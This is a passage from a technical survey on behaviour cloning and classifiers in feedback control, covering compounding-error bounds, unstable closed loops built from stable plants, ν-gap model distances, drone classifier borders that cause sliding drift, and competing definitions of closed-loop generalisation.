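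This is consistent with the fork example. The quadratic bound covers every policy with error rate e, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations and consider only the policy that fits them best. Every demonstration passes the fork, so a learner that fits a few of them will get the fork right. A small p is also a much stronger condition than a small e. At T = 100, a p of 0.01 means one flight in a hundred contains an error. If each of those flights contains just one error, the classifier mislabels only one view in 10,000.

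The conditions matter a good deal in practice:

- M must not grow with T. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each step, with m options each time, then M = m^T and log M = T log m. The bound becomes T² log m / n, and the quadratic growth returns.
- If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, as people do, the rate worsens to T√(log M / n). Halving the bound then takes four times as many demonstrations.
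- The learner must be able to copy the expert exactly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that this often fails, for example because a robot perceives less than the person it copies. They argue that the learner must then interact with its environment, since it is bound to make some mistakes.

The bound is also too loose to certify a real network. A network with ten million weights of 32 bits each has a log M of about 220 million, so the formula would require more demonstrations than anyone will collect. The formula is useful for showing how the bound scales with T. The result also concerns training, so an engineer who receives a finished classifier with a measured error of e still has only the T²e bound.

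### Continuous commands on a stable plant

So far, any action that differs from the expert's has counted as an error. This suits labels, but a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n. In the worst case, it still has zero probability of matching the exact value, so the error rate e is 1. The quadratic bound is then T², which is more than the largest possible cost over T steps.

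They therefore measure error as the distance between the two actions. Small distances seem harmless if the plant is incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories under slightly different inputs stay close. They assume a strong version. For any two trajectories x and x′ under commands u and u′,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖,

where the sum runs over all steps k up to t, C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With ρ = 0.9, a difference between two commands 50 steps ago has only half a percent of its original weight. The plant satisfies this on its own, and it also does so with the expert in control.

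Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, the execution error is exponentially larger than the error on expert data. Ignoring constants, the ratio after T steps is at least 1.05^T, which is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, until the execution error reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The theorem assumes that the learner sees only the expert's demonstrations and does not know the plant's dynamics. It also assumes a "simple" policy, whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

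#### How a stable plant becomes unstable

The proof relies on a pair of plants that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of the pair's parameter, each plant has a state with two coordinates, v and w, and accepts two commands, u₁ and u₂.

- In plant A, the next v is 1.5v + 0.75w + u₁, and the next w is −0.75v + u₂.
- In plant B, the next v is −0.875v + 0.75w + u₁, and the next w is u₂.

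Both plants settle to zero without any control input. Plant A does so even though it multiplies v by 1.5, because v lowers w and w then pulls v back. Each plant has its own expert, which brings the state to zero in one step.

The demonstrations all have v = 0, where both experts choose u₁ = −0.75w and u₂ = 0, so the learner cannot tell from the data which plant it faces. A learner that copies the experts will use u₁ = −0.75w + kv near zero and must guess k. This rule cancels the 0.75w term, which removes the effect that kept plant A stable. The next v is now (1.5 + k)v in plant A and (−0.875 + k)v in plant B. Errors die out in plant A only if k is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in plant B only if k is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of k works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.3125, errors grow by almost 19% a step in both plants, and an error of one millimetre becomes more than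 five metres after 50 steps.

Incremental stability does not help here because the plant is incrementally stable on its own and with its expert, but not with the learned policy. If it were also incrementally stable with the learned policy, the error in execution would stay proportional to the error on expert data, under conditions described in a later section.

A learner can copy a linear rule perfectly from exact data, which would leave v at zero. The full construction therefore adds a nonlinear part to the expert that the learner can only approximate, and the small error in that approximation first pushes v away from zero.

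Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their construction. During one run, the validation loss fell while closed-loop performance got worse, so the version with the lowest loss was one of the worst controllers. Random commands did better than every trained policy, because the plant damps them out by itself.

#### How far the result reaches

The plants are built to be hard, so the theorem does not show that an ordinary robot behaves like this. A few demonstrations with v slightly away from zero would have been enough to distinguish the two plants. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning does avoid exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough and both policies are smooth, even on a plant that is stable only under the expert's control.

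The theorem about simple policies does not cover a classifier with three fixed commands, because its action jumps at every switching surface. Such jumps can even help: for a one-variable version of the problem, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a discontinuous policy that brings the state to zero within a few steps, whichever plant it controls. Smolyanskiy's steering rule is closer to what the theorem covers, because it converts the classifier's probabilities into a smoothly varying angle.

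Discontinuous policies do not help in general, though. If the plant is unstable without control and has enough state variables, then for some problems the extra cost grows exponentially, like 2^T up to a constant ceiling, whatever policy the learner uses. This is true even if the policy is discontinuous or random, or depends on the past. The expert's commands are again continuous, so the quadratic bound for labels still holds.

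### Work from 2026

Many robots now fall between the two settings, because their networks output labels that stand for rounded continuous commands. A steering angle might become one of 36 labels, each covering ten degrees. Cao and Xie ask whether the rounding error grows polynomially or exponentially with T. They find polynomial growth under two conditions. The expert's trajectories must be incrementally stable, and the policy must be smooth in a probabilistic sense, so that two nearby states give almost the same probabilities for each label. For an expert whose labels are random, the extra cost is then at most of order

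T√(log M / n) + T²ε,

where ε is the average rounding error. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second.

A deterministic policy cannot be smooth in this sense, because two states on either side of a switching surface receive different labels with certainty. Cao and Xie therefore relax the condition by ignoring differences between commands below some threshold. Evenly spaced bins can satisfy the relaxed condition because neighbouring labels stand for similar commands, but a rounding scheme that a network learns from data may not. Cao and Xie construct a case with a stable plant, a smooth expert and unlimited data in which the average rounding error on the expert's trajectories is arbitrarily small, yet the policy loses a fixed amount at every step. This happens because rounding sends the policy to states where the scheme works badly.

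If a drone accepts only the commands "left", "forward" and "right" but the expert is a pilot with a continuous stick, the rounding error is large and the bound is of little use. If the expert uses the same three commands, there is no rounding, and the results for discrete labels apply.

Cao and Xie also reply to Simchowitz and colleagues. They show that, on a stable plant, a policy that is smooth in their probabilistic sense has an extra cost of at most order T times its total error on expert data. They also confirm that the exponential growth Simchowitz and colleagues found can still occur with ordinary smooth deterministic policies. Adding random noise to a policy's commands can give it the required smoothness, but the noise also counts as error. With very little noise, nearby states no longer give similar probabilities, and the bound becomes too weak to use.

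Their other remedy is to have the policy choose its actions on a simulated trajectory, which starts from the real initial state and follows a learned model of the plant. The machine then executes those actions without further measurement. The policy's mistakes can no longer change its inputs, and the rounding term falls from T²ε to Tε. The method relies on the plant's stability to absorb any disturbance, and on the model being accurate over the whole trajectory.

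*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) studies policies that choose their next k commands from one measurement and carry them all out before measuring again. Simchowitz and colleagues had found that this avoided exponential error on their construction, and attributed the success to the plant's stability within each chunk. The 2026 paper proves that over T steps, error can grow like 2^T for an ordinary policy and like (k + 1)^(T/k) for a chunked policy that fits the expert over entire chunks. For T = 100 and k = 10, these are about 10^30 and 26 billion, so chunking slows the worst-case growth but does not stop it. A policy that acts at every step but on an older state achieves the same reduction, so the gain does not depend on committing to several commands at once.

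The controller between the policy and the motors also affects which states the policy sees. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) studies robots whose learned policy sends targets to a simple low-level controller, which pushes harder the further the robot is from the target. The controller's gain, which sets how strongly it responds to that distance, affects how prediction errors spread through a run. Two robots with the same policy and the same error on expert data can therefore drift away from the expert's states at different rates if their gains differ.

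## How the place of an error decides its effect

In the canyon, the outcome of the whole flight depended on the one image in a hundred taken at the fork. Few plants have a point where so much depends on one label, but in most of them a wrong label does more harm in some states than in others. Held-out accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it weights each state only by how often it appears in the test set.

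### Two classifiers for one plant

A made-up plant with a single state variable x illustrates the point. At each step the state changes to

x(next) = 1.2x − b,

where the label b is +1 or −1 and also serves as the control action. The correct label is the sign of x, so that the action pushes the state back towards zero. Without any action, x would grow by 20% a step.

The push has a fixed size, so it can overcome only a limited amount of growth. When x is positive and the label is correct, the distance from x to 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, because 5 − (1.2x − 1) = 1.2(5 − x). A state just below 5 therefore moves down, slowly at first, and ends up within 1 of zero. A state above 5 moves up without limit, even if every label is correct. The same happens at −5, with the directions reversed.

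Suppose a tester draws states uniformly between −5 and 5 and scores two classifiers on them.

- Classifier A gives the wrong label whenever x is within 0.5 of zero. This range covers 1 unit out of 10, so A's accuracy is 90%.
- Classifier B gives the wrong label only when x is between 3.4 and 3.7. This range covers 0.3 units, so B's accuracy is 97%.

The table follows A from x = 0.3 and B from x = 4.5.

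| Label number | State under A | A's label | State under B | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | wrong | 4.50 | right |
| 2 | 1.36 | right | 4.40 | right |
| 3 | 0.63 | right | 4.28 | right |
| 4 | −0.24 | wrong | 4.14 | right |
| 5 | −1.29 | right | 3.96 | right |
| 6 | −0.55 | right | 3.76 | right |
| 7 | 0.34 | wrong | 3.51 | wrong |
| 8 | 1.41 | right | 5.21 | right |
| 9 | 0.69 | right | 5.25 | right |
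| 10 | −0.17 | wrong | 5.30 | right |
| 11 | −1.20 | right | 5.36 | right |
| 12 | −0.44 | wrong | 5.43 | right |
| End state | −1.53 | | 5.52 | |

A gets 5 of its 12 labels wrong, but for every starting state between −5 and 5, the state comes within 1.6 of zero and stays there. A wrong label near zero moves the state to a distance between 1 and 1.6, where A's labels are correct and bring it back.

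After one wrong label from B, the state never returns. The error moves x from between 3.4 and 3.7 to between 5.08 and 5.44, above 5, where correct labels can no longer bring it back. States that start between 3.7 and 5 drift down into the interval where B errs and cannot jump over it. The distance to 5 is 1.3 at the top of the interval and 1.6 at the bottom, so a jump would require that distance to grow by a factor of more than 1.23 in one step, and it grows by only 1.2. Every start between 3.4 and 5 therefore diverges, which is 16% of all starts.

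Measuring errors in the loop instead of on test data would not correct the ranking. Once A's state is near zero, between a third and a half of its labels are wrong, compared with 10% in the test. B's error rate in the diverging run is one in 12 and keeps falling as the run gets longer, since all its later labels are correct. The useful quantity here is u in Ross and colleagues' second bound, which measures the harm from one mistake when an expert takes over right after it. An expert could undo any of A's mistakes but not B's.

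In this plant, a wrong label at a positive x becomes irreversible once x reaches 10/3, or about 3.33, because the next state, 1.2x + 1, is then 5 or more. A third classifier could therefore mislabel every state within 3.33 of zero, giving it an accuracy of 33%, and still keep the state between −5 and 5 from every start in that range. It would still be a poor controller, because the state would sometimes come so close to 5 that a small gust or bump could push it over. Under A the state stays at least 3.4 away from that limit.

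The choice of test states also affects the measured accuracy. If the tester had recorded the states while a correct controller was running, and had left out the first few steps, they would all lie within 1 of zero and B would score 100%.

Accuracy still limits the damage in this example. When a classifier makes mistakes only beyond 3.33 on either side, a start diverges if it lies in a mislabelled interval or in one of the intervals that lead to it, each 1.2 times shorter than the next. Their lengths add up to at most six times the length of the mislabelled interval, so the share of starts that diverge is at most six times the error rate. For B that gives 18%, slightly more than the true 16% because some of the intervals overlap. With a classifier of this kind that is 99.9% accurate, at most 0.6% of starts would diverge. The factor of six comes from the plant's growth rate, so it doesn't apply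 to other plants. In a comment on early work on classifiers in the loop, *Classification for Dynamical Systems* (2018) describes a general link of this sort as unexplored. It argues that researchers would ideally find bounds on a classifier's risk (its expected error) that hold for all possible trajectories, and relate those bounds to closed-loop stability.

### Models that match until the loop is closed

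Control engineers have long had a similar problem with models of the plant. A model that predicts the plant well can still lead them to design a bad controller. Åström and Murray's textbook chapter *Robust Performance* illustrates this with two pairs of models. The models are transfer functions, which describe how an output responds to an input. The symbol s in these functions stands for taking a rate of change.

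- P₁ = 100/(s + 1). If the input jumps from 0 to 1, the output climbs to 100 and covers 63% of the distance in the first second.
- P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²). This is the same model with two short lags added, of 0.025 seconds each.
- P₃ = 100/(s − 1). If the input jumps from 0 to 1, the output grows without limit.

P₁ and P₂ look alike in open loop, where the input is fixed in advance. After the jump, their outputs differ by at most about 4.5 on a scale of 100. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a documentation page for a control software library, adds noise to the output of P₁ and notes that it would be very difficult to tell which model fits the data better.

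Unit feedback means that the input is the target minus the output. Under unit feedback P₁ becomes 100/(s + 101), which is stable and settles within a few hundredths of a second. The behaviour of P₂ depends on the roots of (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0. Multiplying out and dividing by 0.000625 gives

s³ + 81s² + 1,680s + 161,600 = 0.

Routh's criterion is a standard test of stability that avoids solving the equation. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the loop is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here 81 × 1,680 is 136,080, which is less than 161,600, so the loop is unstable. Its output oscillates about seven times a second, and the oscillation doubles in size roughly every half second.

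P₁ and P₃ show the opposite. P₁ is stable in open loop and P₃ is unstable, but under unit feedback they become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which are almost the same. Their outputs settle at 0.99 and 1.01. Åström and Murray conclude that comparing open-loop responses may be very misleading if one intends to close the loop.

The lags in P₂ cause trouble because of when they act. Over several seconds, a delay of about 0.05 seconds hardly matters. But the feedback loop around P₁ reacts within about 0.01 seconds, so in P₂ each correction arrives too late and adds to the next error. The textbook chapter has a condition that makes this precise. Let δ be the model's relative error at a given frequency and T the closed-loop response of the model at that frequency. If the error is itself a stable system, the real loop stays stable as long as

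|δ| < 1/|T| at every frequency.

At 1 radian per second, P₂ differs from P₁ by 5%, well within the 101% that the condition allows. At 50 radians per second, the difference is 115%, which exceeds the limit of 113%. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so breaking it does not prove instability, but Routh's criterion shows that the loop with P₂ is unstable.

The error a loop tolerates can vary greatly with frequency. In the chapter's model of a car under cruise control, the loop tolerates a relative error of up to 87% even at the most sensitive frequency, 0.35 radians per second, and up to 510% at 5 radians per second. An engineer can therefore ignore the fast behaviour of the transmission, but needs a reasonable model of how the car responds over several seconds. An average prediction error over all frequencies would not show this difference, much as a classifier's accuracy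 does not show whether a mistake is at 0.3 or 3.5.

#### A distance that takes the loop into account

The usual distance between two models is the largest gap between their responses at any frequency. By this measure P₁ is closer to P₂ (4.8) than to P₃ (infinity), which is the wrong way round for feedback. The Vinnicombe metric, or ν-gap, instead takes the largest value over all frequencies of

|P − Q| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |Q|²)),

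provided that the two models pass a further test, which involves counting the unstable roots of two related equations. If they fail it, the distance is 1. The denominator makes a difference count for little where both responses are large, since strong feedback overcomes it there. For a constant input, P₁ has a gain of 100 and P₃ a gain of −100. They differ by 200, but the formula divides this by 10,001, and the distance is 0.02.

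The textbook chapter gives the ν-gap between P₁ and P₂ as 0.98, while JuliaControl computes 0.89. Evaluating the formula at about 65 radians per second, where it is largest, supports 0.89. Either figure is far above the limit of one third that Vinnicombe recommended for reasonable robustness. The metric is useful because a controller that stabilises one model with a certain margin also stabilises every model whose ν-gap from the first is smaller than that margin.

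Whether an error matters also depends on the controller. JuliaControl notes that lowering the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 makes P₂ stable and reasonably well damped. P₁ still lacks the two lags, but the loop now reacts too slowly for them to matter.

#### The same mismatch in a simulated drone

In *Smart Predict-Then-Control*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) measured both prediction error and control quality for a simulated quadrotor following a path through wind. The controller planned ahead using a model of the quadrotor. They compared five ways of obtaining and using this model.

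| Method | Prediction error (mean square) | Typical distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model for prediction only | 0.0015 | 0.199 m |
| Add a control penalty to the prediction loss | 0.0021 | 0.376 m |
| Judge the model by the control actions it leads to | 0.0024 | 0.073 m |
| The same, with the reference model updated regularly | 0.0026 | 0.060 m |
| Train model and controller together on tracking cost | 0.0028 | 0.084 m |

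The model with the lowest prediction error came fourth out of five at following the path. Li and colleagues explain that a controller may depend heavily on a few of the model's parameters, but fitting for prediction spreads the effort evenly across all of them. The second method was worse at both prediction and control, so the table doesn't show that worse prediction leads to better control.

The methods in the comparison also differ in more than how the model was fitted. The two that evaluate the model by its control actions received a preview of the estimated wind, but the prediction-only method did not, and the last method adjusted the controller too. These advantages may account for some of the improvement. The averages cover only three random seeds. The transfer functions are stronger evidence that prediction accuracy and control performance can diverge, because P₁ and P₂ differ only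 in the two lags.

### Class borders as switching surfaces

For a classifier with fixed commands, the place of an error is a region of the state space. Poonawala and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that linear classifiers, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and common deep networks with rectifier units all divide the space of measurements into pieces with flat sides. The unknown map H, from states to measurements, determines where those sides fall in the state space. A border that is flat in the space of hundreds of scanner readings may be curved in the plane of headings and offsets.

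When the learned border differs from the one the designer intended, the classifier mislabels the states between the two. Closed-loop behaviour depends on where the wrong command pushes the plant from those states, which held-out accuracy does not measure because it only counts how many test states are mislabelled.

Three things can happen where two commands meet at a border.

- Both commands push the state across in the same direction. The trajectory passes through, and a small shift of the border changes only the moment of switching.
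- Each command pushes the state away from the border. Two trajectories that start very close together on opposite sides then end up far apart. Classifier B created a border of this kind at 3.4.
- Each command pushes the state towards the border. The trajectory cannot leave it and moves along it, which control theorists call sliding.

When the plant slides along the border, neither command alone describes its motion. The motion is usually defined by a Filippov solution, in which the plant follows the mixture of the two commands that keeps it on the border. The tutorial *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) lists relay control, friction and electrical circuits with switches among the uses of Filippov solutions. A relay is similar to a classifier with two labels because both can only switch between fixed actions.

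A real classifier runs at a fixed rate and cannot mix commands, so it alternates between them and the plant zigzags across the border in small steps. The tutorial also describes a notion of solution for this case, in which the controller computes the input from the current state and then holds it constant for some time. If the classifier runs fast enough, the zigzag stays narrow and its average is close to the sliding motion.

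#### The differential inclusion

Poonawala and colleagues needed a model that covers sliding and also allows for things the designer doesn't know, such as the curvature of the canyon. They use a *piecewise affine differential inclusion*, written

ẋ ∈ A(x).

An ordinary differential equation gives one rate of change for each state. A differential inclusion gives a set of possible rates, and a trajectory may follow any of them at each moment. "Affine" means that each set consists of mixtures of a few functions of the form Ax + a, and "piecewise" means that these functions differ from region to region.

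1. Find the possible rates for each label. Under the two turning commands, only the heading ψ changes, at a fixed rate.
2. Allow for what is unknown under "forward". On a bend, the path turns away beneath a drone that flies straight, so its heading relative to the path changes. With a speed of 0.5 metres per second, a curvature of up to 0.2 per metre (a bend of 5 metres' radius) and an offset of up to half a metre, ψ may change at up to 0.11 radians per second in either direction. The offset changes at about 0.5ψ.
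3. Give each region of the state plane the set that belongs to its label.
4. Widen each border into a band, and allow any mixture of the neighbouring sets inside it.

The mixtures in step 4 include the sliding solutions. The band also covers every learned border that stays within it, so a proof about the inclusion applies to all of those classifiers. However, the inclusion contains trajectories that the drone could never follow. If one of them leaves the safe set, the proof fails, even though the real system may be safe.

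The guarantee depends on the sets being accurate, and the canyon study has some weak points here. The printed formula for step 2 multiplies the turning rate by the cosine of the largest heading considered. But the drone turns fastest relative to the path at heading zero, where the cosine is 1, so the printed set leaves out some possible motion. The study also approximates the sideways speed by replacing sin ψ with ψ, which overstates the speed by about 1% at 15 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees, the edge of the safe set.

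The band is also narrow. Poonawala and colleagues set its width parameter to 0.05, which their training constraints imply is at most 0.75 degrees of heading on either side of the border. The proof covers the laser-scan classifier only if it reproduces the designed border to within that margin, and the paper describes the match as approximate.

### Drift with every label right

The labelled data in the canyon study imitate the Swiss headband recordings. Every labelled state lies on the centre line and has the heading and label of one of the hiker's three cameras, so the data don't show what the drone should do when it is off-centre. Suppose a classifier uses heading and offset, and only has to separate the three groups with the widest margin. It then puts its borders halfway between the groups, at 15 degrees (π/12 radians) to either side, whatever the offset.

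With such borders the drone can slide out of the canyon. The following calculation uses the paper's constants but is not in the paper. Suppose the canyon bends right with a radius of 5 metres. Headings and offsets to the left are positive.

1. At a heading just under 15 degrees, the label is "forward". The path turns right beneath the drone, so ψ rises at 0.5 × 0.2 × cos 15°, or about 0.097 radians per second.
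2. At a heading just over 15 degrees, the label is "turn right", and ψ falls at 0.15 radians per second.
3. Both commands push the heading towards 15 degrees, so the drone slides along the border. If it spends a share λ of the time flying forward, its heading stays constant when 0.097λ = 0.15(1 − λ), which gives λ = 0.61.
4. While flying forward, it moves sideways at 0.5 × sin 15°, or 0.129 metres per second. While turning on the spot it does not move sideways. Its average drift is 0.61 × 0.129, or about 0.08 metres per second, towards the outside of the bend.

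A drone that enters the bend on the centre line, pointing along the path, reaches a heading of 15 degrees in less than three seconds. About seven seconds after entering the bend, it is half a metre from the centre line and leaves the safe set. If the classifier runs 30 times a second, it outputs "forward" roughly three times for every two outputs of "turn right", and the heading stays within about 0.3 degrees of the border.

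Every label in the data is correct, and the classifier reproduces all of them. It would score 100% on a held-out test with more recordings from the centre line. The canyon used to collect the data was also straight, so a drone pointing along it could keep going "forward" without this steady slide. But a drone pointing 10 degrees to the left would also keep receiving the label "forward" and would move towards the wall, so the straight canyon would not have been safe either.

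Poonawala and colleagues tested a classifier with borders of this kind in a simulator. The offset grew and the drone left the safe set. A second classifier, trained with control constraints as well as the labels, appeared to keep the drone inside. They attribute the growing offset to the fact that the borders do not depend on d, and note that switched-systems theory predicts it. They show one trajectory for each classifier and give no drift rate to compare with the 0.08 metres per second, so the simulation confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

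This failure differs from the distribution shift in the previous section. To turn the rule about headings and offsets into a classifier of laser scans, the researchers used 180 scans from states with a range of headings and offsets, and labelled each scan according to the rule. The classifier therefore had off-centre examples to learn from, but the rule used to label them ignores the offset. The classifier would also be accurate on new off-centre scans if they were labelled in the same way.

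#### Moving the border and tilting it

Moving the borders from 15 degrees to 5 slows the drift to about 0.026 metres per second by the same calculation, so sliding half a metre takes 19 seconds instead of six. The drift stops only if the borders depend on the offset.

For example, suppose that the switch from "forward" to "turn right" happens at

ψ = 15° − 60°d,

with d in metres, and that the border on the other side tilts in the same way. On the centre line, nothing changes. Further to the left, the drone turns right at a smaller heading. It still slides along the border in the right-hand bend, but its heading now falls as its offset grows. At 25 centimetres the heading reaches zero and the sideways motion stops. The drone then follows the bend at a constant offset, alternating between "forward" and "turn right".

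The upright and tilted borders give the same label to every state on the centre line, so testing only those states cannot distinguish them. They disagree on a sixth of the safe set, if all its states are weighted equally. The drone leaves the canyon with one border and stays a quarter of a metre from the centre with the other.

The drone settles at a *switched equilibrium*, a state where neither command alone would hold the plant but alternating between them does. In a 2019 paper, Poonawala and colleagues sketch the closed loop of a classifier trained on the same three kinds of labelled state without any control constraints. The loop has one such equilibrium for bends in each direction, and trajectories approach these equilibria. Poonawala and colleagues use this analysis to explain why the Swiss drone could follow a trail.

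The same kind of data led to a stable loop in 2019 and an unstable one in the canyon study, probably because in 2019 the researchers trained the classifier directly on laser scans. A scan taken near the left wall probably shares some features with one taken from the centre while pointing left, and these shared features would tilt the learned border without any deliberate adjustment. In the canyon study, they first drew the border in the plane of headings and offsets, where the labelled examples have no such features in common.

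In 2019, researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the data to produce a failure. They gave the label "forward" to states half a metre left of the centre line with a heading of 30 degrees, instead of to states on the centre line pointing along the path. With the resulting classifier, the simulated drone crashed on some runs. On the others, it reached a border between "turn left" and "turn right" and oscillated between them. Since neither command includes any forward speed, it stayed where it was. That drone would count as safe if it only had to remain inside an invariant set, so a useful specification must also require progress along the path.

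## Definitions of generalisation for the whole control system

A requirement such as "stay in the canyon and keep moving" applies to a whole flight, so a definition of generalisation for the control system must refer to whole flights too. It must also specify what may differ between the flights an engineer has seen and later flights. Researchers have proposed at least four definitions, which differ in what they allow to change.

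### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

When people say that a learned controller fails to generalise, they may mean that it works under the conditions its builders tested but not under others. They may also mean that its classifier predicts labels well but controls the plant badly.

Let E stand for the conditions of one run, such as the shape of the canyon, the starting state and the wind. Let J(C, E) be the closed-loop cost, between 0 and 1, when classifier C controls the plant in those conditions. If the engineer has tried C in conditions E₁ to E_N, the *conditions gap* is

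(average of J(C, E) over new conditions) − (1/N) Σ J(C, E_i).

The *prediction gap* compares the same closed-loop cost with the prediction error e(C), measured on labelled data:

(average of J(C, E) over new conditions) − e(C).

The prediction gap mixes a rate per run with a rate per label, so its exact size means little. The important question is whether a small e(C) ensures a small cost.

Classifier B from the made-up plant has both gaps. It mislabels 3% of states, but the plant diverges from 16% of starting states, so the prediction gap is 13 percentage points. An engineer who tested B only from starting states within 3 of zero would see no failures, so the conditions gap would be 16 points. Classifier A mislabels 10% of states, but the plant never diverges under it, so its prediction gap is minus 10 points.

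Either gap can be large when the other is zero. The canyon drone whose borders do not depend on its offset leaves the safe set in every long bend with a 5-metre radius, even when every label is correct. If an engineer tests it in such bends, the cost is 1 in every test and in every new bend of the same kind. The conditions gap is therefore zero, and the prediction gap is 1, its largest possible value.

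The four definitions cover changes in conditions or training data. They avoid the prediction gap because they apply directly to the loop, so an engineer can't use them to work out how accurate the classifier must be. Bounds on tracking error in terms of perception error can provide that accuracy requirement, under conditions described in the next section.

| Definition | What changes | What must stay good | What is left out |
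|---|---|---|---|
| Structural stability | The plant's equations of motion, slightly | The overall pattern of trajectories | How large a change is acceptable |
| Cost detectability | The plant, which may match none of the designer's models | The ability to recognise a controller that is failing | How far the plant strays before a switch |
| PAC-Bayes control | The environment, drawn again from the same source | The average closed-loop cost | The worst case, and environments from other sources |
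| Sensitivity to training data | One training example | The plant's final state, which must hardly move | Whether that final state is a good one |

### Small changes to the plant

Poonawala and Topcu (2017), in *Robustness of classifier-in-the-loop control systems*, took their definition from dynamical systems theory. A system is *structurally stable* if every sufficiently small change to its equations of motion preserves the pattern of its trajectories, apart from some continuous stretching. The pattern includes the number and type of equilibria, any closed orbits, and where trajectories lead.

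A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable. It swings forever, so its trajectories are closed orbits, but the slightest friction turns them into spirals that end at rest. If a pendulum already has friction, a slightly longer rod or a little more friction changes the timing of its swings, but it still comes to rest hanging down.

In a classifier-in-the-loop system, the equations are the *vector fields*, the functions that give the state's rate of change under each command. A heavier battery or a steady breeze would change them slightly. In this sense, the loop generalises if its qualitative behaviour stays the same under every small enough change. The engineer therefore needs no probability distribution over batteries or breezes.

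The definition does not specify how small that is. In their later canyon study, Poonawala and colleagues write that the 2017 analysis gave only qualitative guarantees, based on structural stability. In *Classification for Dynamical Systems*, Battistelli and Tesi call the 2017 results promising but describe the approach as a sensitivity-type analysis, which leaves open how to handle more general kinds of uncertainty.

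The made-up plant shows why an engineer also needs numbers. If its growth rises from 20% to 25% a step and every label is correct, it still has a central region from which it returns, with an unstable state on either side. But the limits of that region move from −5 and 5 to −4 and 4, so a plant that starts at 4.5 now diverges instead of returning.

The differential inclusion in the canyon study replaces "small enough" with explicit limits, but Poonawala and colleagues had to choose those limits in advance.

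### Supervisors that choose a controller

Some control systems have several controllers and switch between them. An aircraft might have one for normal flight and another for flight with a jammed rudder. A program called a supervisor monitors the plant's inputs and outputs, uses them to score how well each controller could perform, and selects the one with the best score.

Battistelli and Tesi point out that the supervisor is a classifier that takes a stretch of recorded signals and labels it with the name of a controller. They add that control theorists already have a measure of its generalisation, called *cost detectability*. This is the supervisor's ability to learn from data which controller is appropriate, even when the plant does not match the models the designers used.

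Stefanovic and Safonov formally define cost-detectability for runs in which the supervisor switches controllers only finitely many times. Scores, where higher is worse, are cost-detectable if, for any plant, the final controller's score stays bounded exactly when the recorded signals show no sign of instability. If a controller lets the plant diverge, its score therefore grows without limit, and a supervisor that compares scores will eventually reject it.

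This definition allows a much larger change than structural stability does. The plant may be one that nobody modelled, but at least one of the candidate controllers must be able to control it. The definition puts no limit on what happens before the supervisor switches. A deviation that grows by 20% a step under the wrong controller becomes 38 times as large in 20 steps.

An engineer also cannot apply the definition directly to a network that labels an image "turn left". The network may output a probability for each label, but that probability does not measure how well the corresponding command has been controlling the plant.

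#### Average errors and worst cases

Battistelli and Tesi see a deeper obstacle to connecting the two fields: learning theory mostly gives probabilistic bounds on a classifier's errors, whereas robust stability requires deterministic, worst-case bounds.

A classifier receives a short recording from one of two linear systems and must decide which system produced it. In this problem, the classifier is *correct* only if it is right about every nonzero trajectory that either system can generate, which is a worst-case requirement. If the designer knows both systems exactly and the recording has no noise, they can build a correct classifier. The classifier measures how far the recording is from the nearest trajectory of each system and chooses the closer system. This works if the recording is long enough and no nonzero trajectory fits both systems.

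When the classifier has only examples to learn from, they do not know how to prove correctness. They turn instead to the *expected risk*, the probability of a wrong answer on a new trajectory drawn from the same source as the examples. For a linear classifier trained on L independent examples, an earlier theorem limits this risk, with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of examples, to

(c/L) (R²/m² · log²L + log(1/η)).

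Here c is a constant, R is the largest size of an input, and m is the margin, the distance between the classifier's decision boundary and the nearest example. Battistelli and Tesi show that the margin has a lower bound that depends on how much the two systems' trajectories differ.

They tested whether the method could detect that a simulated system's feedback had stopped working, using recordings of the system with and without feedback. With 50 training recordings of ten measurements each, the classifier misclassified 6.85% of 1,000 new recordings. With only five measurements per recording, one fewer than their theory requires for this system, it was wrong 47% of the time, little better than guessing.

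The guarantee is far weaker than these results. For this pair of systems, even infinitely long recordings give a guaranteed margin of only about 0.0012, so R²/m² is about 750,000. If c were 1, the bound would fall below 100% only after roughly 280 million training recordings. The actual margin may be much wider than the guaranteed one, which would help explain why the results are better than the guarantee.

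Even a tight bound on the expected risk would not establish stability. A supervisor that errs on 1% of recordings might make occasional brief mistakes on every plant or fail permanently on one plant in a hundred, and the expected risk would be the same. A worst-case bound would exclude the permanent failure, but the designer must specify every plant and disturbance that can occur to prove one. That is feasible for an uncertain mass or delay but much harder for the images a camera may produce.

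### Average cost in new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar developed PAC-Bayes control, which still uses probabilities but applies them to whole runs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning theory term for bounds that hold with high probability. An *environment* is everything outside the controller that affects a run, such as the layout of obstacles. Environments come from an unknown distribution, and the engineer has N independent draws to train with.

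The method works with a probability distribution over controllers. Before seeing any training environment, the engineer fixes a distribution P₀, called the prior. Training produces another distribution P, and the machine draws its controller from P before each run. Let J_train(P) be the average cost in the training environments and J_new(P) the expected cost in a new one, with every cost between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

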